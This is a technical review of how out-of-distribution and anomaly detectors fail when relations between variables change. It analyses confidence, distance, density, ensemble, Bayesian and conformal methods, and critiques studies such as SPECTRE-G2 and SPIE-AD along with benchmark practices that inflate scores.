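The simplest confidence detector raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low. With two labels, logits of 6 and 1 give a highest probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 1 and −4, because only the difference matters. A classifier trained only on cars and trucks can therefore assign a dog a very high probability of being a truck, as long as the dog looks more like a truck than a car. When Li and colleagues trained such a classifier, it was about as confident about dogs as about trucks.

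After the drug's effect reverses, the dose model still predicts a 93% chance of a better-than-average response at a dose of 2. Its confidence is lowest, at 50%, for patients on the average dose and rises to 99.99% at a dose of 5, far beyond any in the records. A detector that flags low-confidence predictions would therefore start with the most ordinary doses and reach the most extreme ones last.

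Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and on three sets of unfamiliar images. Thresholds that accepted 95% of the ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. Ordinary photographs that showed several objects made the classifiers unsure which label to choose, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

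They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96% accurate on sentences like those in its training data. When the sentences came from image captions, at least 95% passed as normal, which is no better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random. This failure may be harmless, though, because the task is the same and the model may still judge the captions correctly.

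### Distances between features

The features of a case are the numbers that a network calculates in its next-to-last layer, just before the logits. A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance from a case's features e to the average features μ of the nearest class c:

min over c of (e − μ꜀) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ꜀)ᵀ

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A gap counts for less in directions where normal cases already differ a lot.

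Training teaches a network features that help with its task, and may discard other information. Suppose a network predicts drug response from dose and weight, and weight makes no difference to the response in the training data. The features may then depend on dose alone. Later, a virus weakens the drug's effect in heavier patients. Doctors used to give these patients higher doses and now give them lower ones, so the correlation between weight and dose goes from 0.6 to −0.6. If weights and doses each keep their old distribution, the best possible score based on a single patient's weight and dose has an AUROC of 0.80 for telling new patients from old ones, as in the earlier example of the reversed drug. But a score that uses only the dose-only features has an AUROC of 0.5. Confidence scores fail in the same way, because the network calculates the logits from those features.

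Li and colleagues showed this loss of information in a network trained to recognise planes, cats and trucks. It was about 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Irrelevant features can also hide a change in the relevant ones. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with distribution N(0,1) for normal cases, and abnormal cases differ only by a shift of 3 in one feature. A detector that uses that feature's distance from its average has an AUROC of 0.97, but someone who has never seen an abnormal case doesn't know which feature to use. The squared distance over all 100 features averages 100 for normal cases and 109 for abnormal ones, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a detector that uses it has an AUROC of only 0.67.

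Li and colleagues measured both problems in four networks trained on ImageNet. They first trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, and tested it on new images of both kinds. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples to learn from. The oracle still made errors on the harder sets, which Li and colleagues call irreducible for any detector based on the same features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate some cases that a linear one cannot.

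They then used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful feature directions, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised the AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. However, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for the others, so builders cannot choose one selection that works best for all of them.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, also compared ordinary detectors with a linear classifier that had seen abnormal examples. The gap was smaller than Li and colleagues' argument might suggest. It was 0.02 to 0.10 in most of the harder tests, and almost zero when a network trained on animals and vehicles was tested with photographs of house numbers as the abnormal cases. The largest gap, 0.29, occurred when a network trained on other newsgroups was tested with posts about Macintosh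 hardware as the abnormal cases. Balachandran attributes the gap to fitting detectors only to normal data, which lets them measure how far a case is from normal but provides no evidence about which direction matters.

Balachandran also found that one apparent failure came from a mistake in the test. A detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for recognising office memos as abnormal, but the network's training data and the detector's normal data both included memos. Once Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

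### Familiar and novel features

Many detectors use the highest logit instead of the highest probability, which often works better. The highest logit distinguishes logits of 6 and 1 from logits of 1 and −4, even though both pairs give the same probabilities. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this method works mainly because unfamiliar objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new about them. For example, in a network trained on six kinds of image, a new image of those kinds strongly activates about ten features on average, but an image of another kind activates only about six.

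If the hypothesis is right, a detector can miss an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is also in the image. A photograph of a car next to an unknown machine contains everything the network needs to recognise a car, so the highest logit stays high. Conversely, a car half hidden behind a wall can cause a false alarm. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes that detectors that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of truly novel features.

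New variables cause the same problem. If a patient's record lists an unfamiliar second medicine but is otherwise ordinary, every feature the network has learned may take a normal value.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of the lost information. They argue that classifiers learn small weights that suppress features irrelevant to the known classes, although those features could help recognise unknown ones. Their detector uses the features before and after this suppression, and significantly outperformed earlier methods on several types of network. It can't recover information that never reached the features.

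### Density and reconstruction error

A density model learns how probable each case is under normal conditions, and a detector built on it flags the improbable ones. But whether a case should be flagged also depends on how common such cases are under abnormal conditions, which cannot be learned from normal data.

Suppose a faulty pump starts to give every patient the average dose, X = 0. This is a changed mechanism, and anyone who looked at ten identical doses would notice it. But 0 was already the most probable dose, so each record looks more normal than before. Even a detector that knows the exact distribution of doses and responses before the fault has an AUROC of 0.29, far worse than guessing.

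Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse density model makes a better detector. Normal cases follow N(0,1) and abnormal ones N(2,1). The true normal density is symmetric about 0, so a detector based on it gives 2 and −2 the same anomaly score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the normal cases far below 0 gives larger values higher anomaly scores, which is correct here, and its AUROC is 0.92. Li and colleagues also found that, with ImageNet features, detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved as they made a density model fit the normal data less well.

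Density models of images also sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those in the training data, according to *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). The paper attributes this to errors in the estimated densities. Better estimates would not help detect the faulty pump, however, because that detector already uses the correct density.

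One repair is to flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. Over 50 records, the faulty pump would raise the average log density by about 3.5 standard errors, which is enough to detect. But Li and colleagues object that what counts as typical depends on what we choose to measure. In a standard bell curve with 100 dimensions, nearly every sampled point is about 10 units from the centre. The central point is therefore atypical if we measure distance from the centre, but typical if we measure the average of the coordinates, which is 0 at that point.

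Reconstruction detectors compress a case, or add noise to it, and then reconstruct the original from the result. For example, a detector could summarise each patient's dose X and response Y by their average, the best linear summary in a single number, and restore both values as that average. Its error is (X − Y)²/2. Now suppose patients start to differ in the severity of their illness, a hidden confounder. Each unit of severity raises the dose by 1 and the response by 1 (0.6 through the dose and 0.4 directly). The difference X − Y does not change, so the detector has an AUROC of 0.5 however strong the confounder is. If severity has a variance of 1, the variance of doses doubles, so a simple check of the doses would find the change.

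Large models can also restore things they were never trained on. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to remove noise from images. It often accurately restored photographs of textures absent from its training data. As a detector, it performed reasonably well on images of plants and animals but failed badly on the textures.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

After training on 10,000 records, the slopes in an ensemble of dose models differ by about 0.008, so at a dose of 2 their predictions differ by about 0.016. If the drug's effect then reverses, the models still predict an average response of 1.2, but the true average is −1.2. The error of 2.4 is 150 times the spread of the predictions. If the models had trained on a million records before the reversal, the error would be 1,500 times the spread.

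The models are all straight lines, so their disagreement measures only the uncertainty about which straight line fits. It does not show whether the slope will stay the same.

A more flexible family would help at extreme doses, where different curves can fit the records equally well. It would help much less at a dose of 2, because about 110 of the 10,000 records have doses between 1.9 and 2.1. Averaging those records alone gives a standard error of only 0.08, and the true response is 30 standard errors away.

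Retraining may not increase the disagreement either. Suppose the hospital adds 10,000 records from after the reversal and trains a new ensemble on all 20,000. The best single slope is now 0, so the models' estimates of the drug's effect will all be close to 0 and differ by only about 0.01, even though the drug had a strong effect in both periods.

A Bayesian analysis has the same limitation. It replaces the separate models with a posterior, a probability for each possible slope given the data. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that when no member of a family is correct, the posterior still narrows, under standard conditions, around the member closest to the true distribution, and more data generally do not fix the problem.

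The posterior's width can also be wrong. For the 20,000 mixed records, its standard deviation is about 0.007, but estimates from repeated samples would vary by about 0.009. Jewson reviews a remedy that gives the data less weight by raising their probability to a power below 1. A power of 0.58 would correct the width here, but the posterior would still be centred on 0, about 65 standard deviations from each of the true slopes, 0.6 and −0.6.

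Even the claim that the posterior finds the closest member has exceptions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an experiment in which a fair coin was tossed for each data point. On heads, X was a random number between −1 and 1 and Y was pure noise. On tails, both were 0. The best prediction of Y was always 0, and the simplest model made that prediction. However, all the models assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. As the data accumulated, the posterior favoured increasingly complex models, which predicted badly. Reducing the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power, about 0.4 in one example, restored good predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether the same failure happens with real data needs further study.

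Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier for planes, dogs and trucks on increasing amounts of data. As the posterior narrowed, the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was little better than a single model. They argue that if posterior uncertainty were the right measure of abnormality, unlimited normal data would imply that abnormal cases do not exist.

### Conformal prediction

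Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to give a range for the next outcome. The hospital sets aside, say, 999 records, calculates the size of the model's error on each, and takes the 950th smallest. The range for a new record runs from the prediction minus this number to the prediction plus this number, and it will contain the outcome at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one, but only if new records come from the same source as the 999.

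For the dose model, the range is about 1.57 either side of the prediction. At a dose of 2, it runs from −0.37 to 2.77. If the drug's effect reverses, the range stays the same but contains only 15% of the responses at that dose and 72% of responses overall. Monitoring the width of the range would therefore not detect the reversal.

If the hospital records the responses, it can also count how many fall outside their ranges. This check is nearly the same as the earlier alarm for prediction errors above 1.6. Among 50 patients, the hospital would expect about 14 such responses after the reversal, instead of two or three. Conformal prediction therefore reliably limits the false alarm rate, but the number of violations it detects depends on what the hospital measures.

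### Thresholds for unforeseen threats

A detector with a good score can still fail if its threshold is wrong. Suppose normal scores follow N(0,1) and the builders expect a fault that raises scores by 3. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of these faults, with false alarms on 7% of normal cases. If an unforeseen fault raises scores by only 1, the same threshold catches 31%. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not measure how well the threshold the builders chose will work.

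In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowing the threat in advance helps. They built 24 detectors to reject a classifier's wrong answers and tested each on nine threats, including new kinds of object, blurred images and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they set thresholds in four ways: with normal data alone, with examples of that threat added, with examples of the other eight added, and with examples of all nine added.

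Thresholds worked best when the builders had examples of only the actual threat. Without such examples, normal data alone worked at least as well as normal data plus examples of the other eight threats. Adding examples of the actual threat to those of the other eight made no significant difference, probably because the other examples diluted them. Dang and colleagues conclude that testing a detector on the same threats used to tune it may not show how it will perform against unforeseen ones. They suggest that examples from a narrower category, closer to the expected threat, might work better.

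### Larger models, artificial outliers and combined signals

Standard detectors are still useful when an input differs from the training data in ways that the model's features capture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for Europe, and a camera fault that blurs images. Larger models may capture more such differences because they learn more varied features from more varied data.

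Li and colleagues confirm that larger networks and varied training data help. With the highest predicted probability as the score, the share of their hardest unfamiliar images that passed as normal fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest, which had trained on images from across the internet. But even with the largest network's features, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. Some other models improved sharply because their earlier training had included the supposedly unfamiliar categories, which is a real benefit but does not show that a detector can find what nobody anticipated.

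The problem persists in more recent models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests eight networks on difficult images found within ImageNet's validation set, using the best of 21 detectors for each network. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detectors also accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the abnormal ones. For models that connect images with text, results depended heavily on the words the researchers thought of to describe what might be abnormal.

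Another approach, outlier exposure, was introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues. It adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability for them. When Li and colleagues tried this, detection improved for most sets of new objects but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs. The classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%, because the training had made its predictions uncertain for too many kinds of images.

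They also tried adding an "other" category to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) develops methods that generate artificial outliers or find real ones in unlabelled data, so builders don't have to collect them by hand. The artificial outliers still have to resemble the abnormal cases that eventually occur.

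Combining detectors helps if they fail on different cases. Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a feature-distance score, which improved texture detection for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two image sets. Both scores depend on the same features, so neither can supply information that those features lack. Adding a signal from another source, such as recorded outcomes, avoids this limitation.

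Most of these experiments test new kinds of image, where a single input can be plainly abnormal. In many structural violations every input is ordinary, so larger models and photographs of unrelated objects are unlikely to help much. Artificial outliers might help if they broke the relations between variables. For example, the hospital could pair each patient's dose with another patient's response and train a classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The classifier would learn that high doses normally go with good responses, so after the drug's effect reversed it would, on average, rate new pairs as more likely to be shuffled. The builders would not have to foresee the reversal, but they would have to record responses and decide which variables to shuffle.

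## What experiments on structural violations have found

Two studies from 2026 test detectors on broken relations between variables instead of unusual inputs. Ray introduced all four kinds of structural violation and compared 13 detectors. Banerjee and Gupta changed the dynamics of systems such as drones and insulin pumps while keeping individual sensor readings ordinary.

### Ray's six variables

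Ray generated his main dataset from a causal model that he wrote himself:

X₁ ~ N(0,1)

X₂ = 0.8X₁ + e₂

X₃ = −0.5X₁ + 0.4X₁² + e₃

X₄ = 0.7X₂ + e₄

X₅ = tanh(0.9X₃) + e₅

Y = 0.6X₄ + 0.5X₅ + 0.3X₁ + e₆

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The noise terms are independent, and here we take each to have a standard deviation of 0.3. Ray trained the detectors on 10,000 records and generated 2,000 test records for each violation:

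| Violation | New rule | Effect on X₁ to X₅ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden confounder U | X₂ = 0.8X₁ + 0.6U + e₂ and X₄ = 0.7X₂ + 0.6U + e₄ | Variance of X₂ rises from 0.73 to 1.09, and of X₄ from 0.45 to 1.49 |
| Changed mechanism | X₄ = 0.35X₂² + e₄ | Mean of X₄ rises from 0 to 0.26, and its variance falls from 0.45 to 0.22 |
| New variable X₆ | Adds 0.8X₆ to Y | None |
| New interaction | Adds 0.5X₂X₃ to Y | None |

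Two of these changes, the confounder and the changed mechanism, clearly shift the distributions of single variables, although Ray intended all of them to be too subtle to do so. With the confounder, a detector using only the size of X₄ would have an AUROC of 0.68. Across 50 records, X₄'s variance would rise by more than 11 standard errors.

The new variable and the interaction don't affect the five inputs, so only a detector that receives Y could find them. Ray's detectors apparently did not receive Y. The new variable raises the standard deviation of Y around its predicted value from 0.3 to 0.85, so a score based on the difference between Y and its predicted value would have an AUROC of 0.79. All 13 detectors had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

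### Twelve tests

Ray also planted violations in three other datasets: census records of people's incomes (the Adult dataset), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a simulated agent moving on a grid. The table shows AUROCs for his own detector, SPECTRE-G2, and for two of the 12 existing methods that he compared it with:

| Data | Violation | SPECTRE-G2 | Mahalanobis distance | Deep ensembles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
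| Artificial | Confounder | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.377 |
| Artificial | Mechanism | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.606 |
| Artificial | New variable | 0.523 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Artificial | Interaction | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.489 |
| Incomes | Confounder | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| Incomes | Mechanism | 0.513 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Incomes | New variable | 0.513 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| Photographs | Confounder (red tint) | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
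| Photographs | Mechanism (inverted brightness) | 0.734 | 0.530 | 0.690 |
| Photographs | New variable (blur) | 0.824 | 0.670 | 0.655 |
| Grid | Mechanism | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.671 |
| Grid | New object | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.531 |

The other ten methods include several based on a classifier's confidence, three based on conformal prediction, and one that learns to distinguish real records from random noise. SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 tests, but some of its competitors were weak. One of them, DUQ, scored exactly 0.5 in every run on three of the four datasets, as it would if it gave every case the same score.

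### Why the ensembles were more confident about abnormal cases

An AUROC of 0.377 means the deep ensemble usually rated abnormal cases as more normal than the normal ones. Ray's version averages the probabilities from five networks and rates a case as more abnormal when the highest average probability is lower. The confounder makes extreme values of X₄ more common. Since Y rises with X₄, a classifier is most confident about whether Y is high or low when X₄ is extreme, so the confounder makes it more confident on average.

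Ray's equations allow a rough check of this explanation. The predicted outcome, 0.6X₄ + 0.5X₅ + 0.3X₁, normally has a standard deviation of about 0.60, and the confounder raises it to about 0.86. If the classifier predicts whether Y is above or below average, and is more confident when the predicted outcome is further from the average, the AUROC should be about 0.39. Six of the 12 existing methods scored between 0.375 and 0.379, and all six are based on confidence or a similar measure.

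Reversing the score would help with the confounder but not with the changed mechanism, for which the ensemble's AUROC was 0.606. The changed mechanism makes X₄ less variable and the classifier less confident. Evidential deep learning, in which a network estimates how much evidence it has for each label, had the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.632 for the confounder and 0.420 for the mechanism. Both methods' results depend on whether a violation makes the inputs more or less extreme.

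### How SPECTRE-G2 works

SPECTRE-G2 calculates eight scores for each case. Some measure the case's distance from the training data, while others measure the confidence of five networks or the disagreement among them. For tables with at most 30 columns, it adds a "causal" score, which is the average squared error when predicting each variable from all the others. This score targets broken relations most directly.

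To choose among the scores, SPECTRE-G2 generates artificial abnormal cases. It starts from two training records, xₐ and x_b, and extrapolates past the first:

x = αxₐ + (1 − α)x_b, with α between 1.2 and 3

SPECTRE-G2 also generates random noise with four times the covariance of the training data. It then ranks the scores by how well they separate these artificial cases from normal ones. If the best score has an AUROC of at least 0.72, the method uses that score alone. Otherwise it averages the best two.

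The artificial cases have more extreme values than the training records but roughly the same correlations. Ranking the scores on these cases therefore favors scores that are sensitive to extreme values, and provides little evidence about which score would detect that two variables are no longer correlated when each stays within its usual range. The ranking also happens before the detector receives any test data, so the choice of scores cannot adapt to a particular violation.

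The rule also casts doubt on how much SPECTRE-G2 combines its scores. On the artificial data, simple distance from the average record should separate the extreme cases with an AUROC of about 0.9, well above 0.72, so the rule should select a single score. Yet Ray reports a slightly lower average AUROC for a version restricted to one score (0.593) than for the full detector (0.598). If the full detector was already using one score, the two versions should have been identical.

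### How close the detectors came to the best possible score

We can calculate the best possible AUROC for the confounder from Ray's equations. The confounder adds 0.6U to both X₂ and X₄, so the most useful quantity is the sum of their deviations from the old rules:

(X₂ − 0.8X₁) + (X₄ − 0.7X₂)

Its standard deviation is 0.42 normally and 1.27 with the confounder, about three times as large. The best possible AUROC for a single record is therefore (2/π) × arctan(3) = 0.795. SPECTRE-G2's 0.749 is close to that limit.

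This calculation also shows that the 0.3 in Ray's noise term, N(0, 0.3), is the standard deviation rather than the variance. If it were the variance, the best possible AUROC would be 0.684, but SPECTRE-G2 and two other detectors scored well above that.

For the changed mechanism, SPECTRE-G2 reaches an AUROC of 0.677, well below the best possible value of about 0.82. Simply measuring the gap between X₄ and 0.7X₂ would give about 0.69, but a builder would have to know to check that relation.

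Combining scores helps little on the artificial data. Averaged over the hidden-confounder and changed-mechanism tests, SPECTRE-G2 has an AUROC of 0.713, and the Mahalanobis distance alone has 0.711. Ray found that removing any one score lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.0018, but that average covers five test sets, including one with no anomalies and two with anomalies that do not affect the inputs.

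The results on photographs better support using several scores. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless for inverted brightness, while a confidence method called ODIN reached 0.733 and SPECTRE-G2 reached 0.734. SPECTRE-G2 was at or near the top in every test, which helps builders who don't know in advance which score will work.

Ray used some knowledge of the violations when he designed the detector. He strengthened one part of its training after seeing that this helped it detect the changed mechanism, and he reports that the AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.668 as a result. The effect is small, but in a test of unknown unknowns, the violations used for testing should not influence the detector's design.

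### Is 0.523 better than chance?

With 2,000 normal and 2,000 abnormal records, an AUROC that is truly 0.5 has a standard error of

√((2,000 + 2,000 + 1)/(12 × 2,000 × 2,000)) = 0.009

The value of 0.523 for the new variable is therefore about 2.5 standard errors above chance. A gap that large in either direction would occur in about one in 90 tests if there were nothing to detect. The result for the interaction is almost the same, but the two results are not independent, because both test sets are compared with the same normal records.

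Even so, 0.523 is poor evidence that SPECTRE-G2 detected either violation. If it receives only X₁ to X₅, normal and abnormal inputs have the same distribution, so the expected AUROC of any detector is 0.5. If the normal records in the comparison happened to be slightly more typical than average, both results would be too high.

Ray's results on the income data point to another possible cause. Most methods have an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.277 on these data. A detector that guesses at random would score the share of abnormal cases in the test, which is 0.277 for 2,000 abnormal records and 5,210 normal ones. This suggests that the test used 5,210 normal records instead of the 2,000 Ray describes. The validation set, which SPECTRE-G2 uses to calibrate its scores, should contain 5,210 records. If Ray used it for the comparison, SPECTRE-G2 may have scored the normal records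 as slightly more normal than it would have scored fresh ones.

Ray repeated each experiment with five random seeds and took the small differences between runs as evidence of stability. But he generated the data with fixed seeds, so the differences mainly reflect retraining, not variation between test samples. Some of the reported standard deviations are also wrong. Most of those given for the false-alarm rates match the standard deviations of the AUROCs to four decimal places. One method has an average false-alarm rate of 99.4% with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, five runs with that average could have a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points.

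### Census records with flipped labels

In the income data, a model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000. To simulate a changed mechanism, Ray flipped this label at random for half of the people with middling education. To simulate a new variable, he invented an inheritance and flipped the label for some of the people who had it. He left the recorded features unchanged in both cases.

The scores confirm that only the labels differ between the two test sets. Ten of the 13 methods have the same AUROC for both violations, to four decimal places, and two of the other three use randomness when they score a case. We would expect this if the test sets contain the same people and the detectors never receive the labels.

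Ray suggests that the anomalies may have been too weak or the sample too small. But larger samples or more frequent flips would not help a detector that uses only the features; it would need some of the true labels.

The income confounder has a small detectable effect. Ray gave 20% of people a wealthy family, which raised their recorded education by one level and flipped the labels of 35% of this group. At least 80% of the records keep their original features, so under the ceiling given earlier, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.68. The best result, SPECTRE-G2's 0.525, is about three standard errors above chance.

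Four of the 12 tests, two on the artificial data and two on the income data, change only an outcome that the detectors do not receive. SPECTRE-G2 had the highest AUROC in all four, and these make up more than a third of its 11 wins.

### Blurred photographs and unfamiliar rewards

For the photographs, Ray used a network that others had trained on a larger collection to reduce each image to 512 numbers, which he gave to the detectors. He then altered the images as the table describes. These changes are structural in the sense that they alter the rule linking an object to its picture. However, the correct label for a blurred frog is still "frog", and the blur is visible without knowing the label. The experiments therefore resemble standard tests with corrupted images and provide little evidence about violations in which every input looks ordinary.

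The causal score is also not used in them, because SPECTRE-G2 calculates it only for small tables. SPECTRE-G2's AUROC of 0.824 on blur must therefore come from the ordinary scores.

The red tint comes closer to testing a relation, because Ray applied it only to odd-numbered classes, which makes colour depend on the type of object. Half of the images in that test are unchanged, so a detector that recognised every tinted image and treated all the others alike would have an AUROC of 0.75. The best result was 0.540.

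On the grid, an agent receives a reward that depends on its distance from an object. In training, rewards were always between −1 and 1.5. The new object gives a reward of 2 at certain distances and −0.5 at all others. The changed mechanism replaces the smoothly varying rewards with four values, two of them outside the training range. The detectors must have received the rewards, or something that changed with them, to score as high as 0.98. A simple check of the rewards would also reveal these changes, so the high scores do not show that a detector had learned how reward depends on distance.

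### Changed dynamics with ordinary readings

Banerjee and Gupta found that normal and abnormal data have visibly different distributions in most existing datasets. They try to avoid such differences in their own eight benchmarks by changing only a system's dynamics. The benchmarks include simulations of a drone, an aircraft and an insulin pump, and recordings from real insulin pumps and from people with epilepsy. They found no significant difference between normal and abnormal readings using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

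*Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) supports their criticism of existing datasets. It examines eight widely used public benchmarks and checks whether each labelled anomaly involves an unusual value in a single sensor, a change in the correlations between sensors, or both. Across a range of reasonable thresholds, the correlations never changed without some sensor also deviating from its own history. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks without comparing sensors.

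Banerjee and Gupta conclude that unknown unknowns are not out-of-distribution, but this is plausible only for each variable's separate distribution. Suppose that a sensor's reading is 0.9 times the previous reading plus noise, and that a fault changes the factor to −0.9. With noise of variance 0.19, the readings follow N(0,1) both before and after the fault. But successive readings, which used to be similar, now usually have opposite signs, so their joint distribution has changed.

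Their detector calculates a system's equations from the recorded data. If normal and abnormal recordings had the same joint distribution over time, any calculation would give the same distribution of results for both, and no detector could distinguish them. The detector's success therefore shows that the abnormal recordings are out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense.

The distinction helps explain why other methods fail. Many existing detectors use several sensors and several moments at once, so they could in principle find the change. Their poor results show that they do not measure the right relation well enough, or that their thresholds are badly set.

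### Two practices that inflate scores

Banerjee and Gupta also criticise how researchers evaluate time-series detectors. One common practice, point adjustment, counts every reading in an abnormal period as detected if the detector flags any of them. According to *Position* (2024), researchers introduced it to help calibrate thresholds on held-out data, but it favours noisy predictions.

An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 readings are abnormal, in ten periods of 100 readings each, and that a program raises an alarm at random on 3% of readings. It will flag about 30 abnormal readings and 270 normal ones. Its precision is 10%, and its recall (the share of abnormal readings it finds) is 3%. The usual summary is the F1 score:

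F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, a program flags 3% of readings at random, without using the data, and has an F1 score of 0.05, where 1 is perfect. Point adjustment counts a whole abnormal period as detected if it contains at least one alarm. For a period of 100 readings, the probability of this is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%, so about 950 abnormal readings now count as detected. Precision rises to 78% and F1 to 0.86.

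The other practice is to choose the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels, which is impossible in real use because nobody has the labels of future anomalies. In the example, alarm rates of 1% and 10% would yield adjusted F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.69, so someone who tried all three rates on the test data would report the 0.86.

To demonstrate the problem, Banerjee and Gupta built a method with no trained model. It calculates statistics such as the mean and standard deviation for a stretch of normal data, then flags any later stretch whose statistics differ by more than a set percentage. They chose the normal stretch and the percentage by searching for the best result on the test data. This method matched or beat trained detectors when both practices were used. The trained detectors did much worse on the eight benchmarks without those practices.

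The comparison shows that a high score obtained this way is no evidence that a detector has learned anything. It does not prove that training is useless, because the untrained method had access to the test labels. Zhu et al. (2026) conclude in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* that current ways of using newer, large pre-trained models to find anomalies in time series are insufficient.

### Checking the equations of motion

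Banerjee and Gupta's own detector is called SPIE-AD. It looks for changes in the rules that generate the readings, in these steps:

1. Divide normal sensor data into short windows.
2. For each window, find a small set of equations that describe how fast each variable changes. With two variables and terms up to squares, there are six candidate terms, and the method sets most of their coefficients to zero.
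3. Refine the remaining coefficients with a neural network. It keeps them close to their first estimates, solves the equations, and compares the solution with the recorded signals.
4. Collect the coefficients from many normal windows. Use other normal windows to find the range in which a new window's similarity to this collection usually lies.
5. In use, recover the coefficients of each new window and raise an alarm if their similarity falls outside that range.

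The third step matters because noisy data make the first estimates vary a lot between windows, which can hide a real change or cause false alarms.

For example, suppose that a drone's speed v responds to a command u according to

rate of change of v = −v + u

The coefficients of v and u are −1 and 1. If a fault reverses the controls, they become −1 and −1. SPIE-AD measures a window's similarity to the normal windows by multiplying matching coefficients, adding the products, and averaging the sums over the normal windows. A normal window scores (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 2, and a window with reversed controls scores (−1)(−1) + (−1)(1) = 0. A score of 0 is far outside the normal range, even if the speeds and commands, viewed separately, look the same as before.

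This measure of similarity can miss changes that offset each other. If the drag on the drone halves and the controls become 50% stronger, the coefficients will be −0.5 and 1.5, and the score will be 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the same as in normal operation. A detector that compared each coefficient separately would catch the change.

An earlier detector from the same laboratory does compare them separately. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, simulated a faulty insulin cartridge that delays delivery while the pump's log shows nothing wrong. Four of the nine simulations with the fault also included an unrecorded "phantom" meal. The patient's glucose stayed above the safety limit of 70 mg/dl in every simulation. But in the five with only the cartridge fault, the coefficient for how quickly insulin leaves the fluid around the body's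 cells fell from 0.098 per minute to between 0.053 and 0.068. The detector's score, based on the largest relative change in any coefficient, was at least 0.27 in all nine faulty simulations, compared with a normal range of about −0.02 to 0.04.

The faults are so far outside this range that the detections are in little doubt. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because the range comes from only six normal simulations. A seventh would have a 2/7 (29%) chance of scoring above or below all six. Maity and colleagues widened the range slightly, but six cases are too few to guarantee that 95% of normal cases will fall inside it.

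A check on coefficients can also detect an error earlier than a check on outputs. In a toy example from *Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024), an error begins at time 20. A monitor of the system's output detects it at time 30.1, after the output has crossed a safety limit, while the check on coefficients flags the segment that starts at time 20. In practice, the delay of the coefficient check would depend on how much data the method needs to recover the coefficients.

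Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD outperformed the existing methods on all eight benchmarks and on six other real-world datasets, without either of the inflating practices. It needs no examples of anomalies, but it assumes that a few equations can describe the system, and its builders have to choose settings such as the window length for each application. Each window must also contain enough variation to determine the coefficients. For example, no calculation can reveal that the drone's controls have reversed if nobody moves them.

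### What the two studies support together

In both studies, standard detectors often fail when a relation changes, but for different reasons. For four of Ray's violations, the detectors did not receive the outcome that changed, so improving their algorithms could not help. In Banerjee and Gupta's benchmarks, the sensors record the changed relation, and SPIE-AD finds it by measuring that relation over a window of time.

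The studies therefore provide good evidence for recording both sides of an important relation and monitoring how they vary together, but much weaker evidence that one detector can find unknown unknowns in general, partly because both teams chose the violations themselves. SPIE-AD works for systems with fairly simple equations of motion, which census records don't have. SPECTRE-G2 accepts many kinds of data, but it scores cases one at a time and does best when a violation also makes the inputs look unusual.

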